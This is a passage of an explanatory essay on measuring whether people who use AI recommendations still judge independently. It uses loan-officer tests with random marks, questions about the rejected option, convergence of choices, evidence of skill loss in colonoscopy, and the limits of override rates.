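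The bank should also include some pairs in which one business is better at every approved weighting, and sometimes mark the worse one, much as the trials with planted errors did. Officers who follow the mark only in open pairs are using it as a tie-breaker, but those who also follow it in clear pairs probably aren't comparing the businesses. If the real system explains its recommendations, the test has to give an explanation that supports whichever business is marked, such as "creates more jobs" for the bakery or "only repair shop for miles" for the garage.

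Putting random marks on live applications without telling anyone would be wrong, so the bank should use old or invented files and tell the officers in advance that some of the marks are random. This warning will probably make them more careful than usual, so the test may understate the marks' effect on their decisions.

### Naming the rival, and agreeing too much

Turchi, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing the Synergy Gap*, want evaluations to cover how people reach a decision, including whether they keep their autonomy or merely approve what the system recommends. A simple check is to hide the screen after the officer chooses, then ask her which option came second and what she gave up by rejecting it. "The garage, and people here will now drive twenty miles for repairs" is a good answer if the file supports it, but "The others scored lower" is inadequate because it only repeats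 the ranking.

A bad answer is more informative than a good one, because people are good at finding reasons after the fact. An officer who repeatedly can't say what the runner-up did better probably never weighed it, but one who chose the bakery because of the mark may still defend the choice fluently. The bank can check for this by asking the same questions during the swap test. If the mark still changes most choices, and officers explain their choices equally well whichever business carries it, good explanations aren't evidence of independent judgement.

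The bank should also check whether different people's choices converge. If officers without a recommendation split evenly between the bakery and the garage, two of them picked at random will agree half the time. If a mark on either one moves the split to 80–20 in its favour, two officers who see the same mark will agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). The mark produces this extra agreement, so agreement on the bakery isn't evidence that it was the better loan. An officer who saw the mark on the bakery and one who saw it on the garage would agree only 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2).

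The bank wants some consistency, but convergence becomes a problem when officers start making the same mistakes, because a second officer's opinion will no longer catch them. In open choices, the harm may be visible only across the whole bank, for example if every branch funds bakeries and none funds a repair shop. The bank should therefore compare the spread of choices with and without the system, and check which kinds of business get less funding when officers use it.

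### Performance without the tool

Most experiments last an hour or so, and *AutoAnalysis* warns that its averages don't establish how working with AI affects learning or skills over time. The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced software for spotting polyps. They compared examinations that doctors did without the software before and after its introduction. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

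Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the software may not be the cause. The study compared two periods and had no control group of doctors who never used it. Critics pointed out that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled between the periods, so busier doctors might have missed more. The detection rate in examinations with the software was 25.3%, also below the earlier rate without it, which would be odd if the software helped and nothing else had changed.

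Three months is also a short time to lose a skill that took years to learn, so the doctors may instead have become less attentive when no software prompted them. In that case, a reminder or some practice might restore their performance quickly, whereas lost skill would need retraining. The study can't show which happened.

A hospital introducing such software could get better evidence by starting with randomly chosen departments, using the rest as a control group, and doing a random share of examinations without the tool. This would be unlikely to detect the problem in individual doctors. If one doctor's detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4% over 200 examinations before and 200 after, the drop would be only about 1.4 standard errors. Recorded examinations with known findings would give a clearer result, because every doctor could review the same ones.

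The bank can give its officers a set of old files each year and hide the model's predictions. New recruits need this test most, since they may never have judged a loan without the model. They have no earlier results of their own, so the fair comparison is with recruits who learned the job before the bank introduced the model.

Losing a skill does little harm if nobody will need it again, but a person who has to catch the system's errors still needs enough skill to recognise them. An organisation that relies on human oversight therefore can't treat the loss as harmless.

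### What an override rate can't show

The override rate is the share of recommendations that people reject. Collecting it is easier than running any of these tests, but a low rate does not establish either that the system is good or that its users have stopped thinking.

The officer with 83 right answers overrode the model in 8 of 100 cases, rejecting 5 right predictions and 3 wrong ones. At the same override rate, an officer who rejected 8 wrong predictions would have 93 right answers, and one who rejected 8 right predictions would have 77.

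A low rate can also mean that people agree with the system for their own reasons, that disagreeing is too burdensome, or that a filter has already removed what they would have chosen. In Dane County, judges who saw the recommendation departed from it in 24.5% of cases, and their decisions matched it in the other 75.5%. That agreement can't all be attributed to the recommendation, because judges who hadn't seen it made the decision it recommended in 69.9% of cases.

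A high rate of departing from recommendations doesn't prove careful judgement either. The Utah judges departed from the recommendation in more than half of all cases even when they saw it, but this doesn't show that their decisions were right.

An organisation can make the figure more useful by hiding the recommendation in a random sample of cases, as the court experiments did. If a bank's loan officers disagree with 20% of hidden recommendations and 3% of visible ones, seeing the recommendations is changing many of their decisions. The bank can then compare how the loans in the two groups turned out.

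If the override rate falls from 10% to 2% while the software and the mix of applications stay the same, the officers' behaviour has probably changed. They may have learned when the model is right, or they may have stopped opening the accounts. The bank can find out which by giving them files in which it knows the model is wrong.
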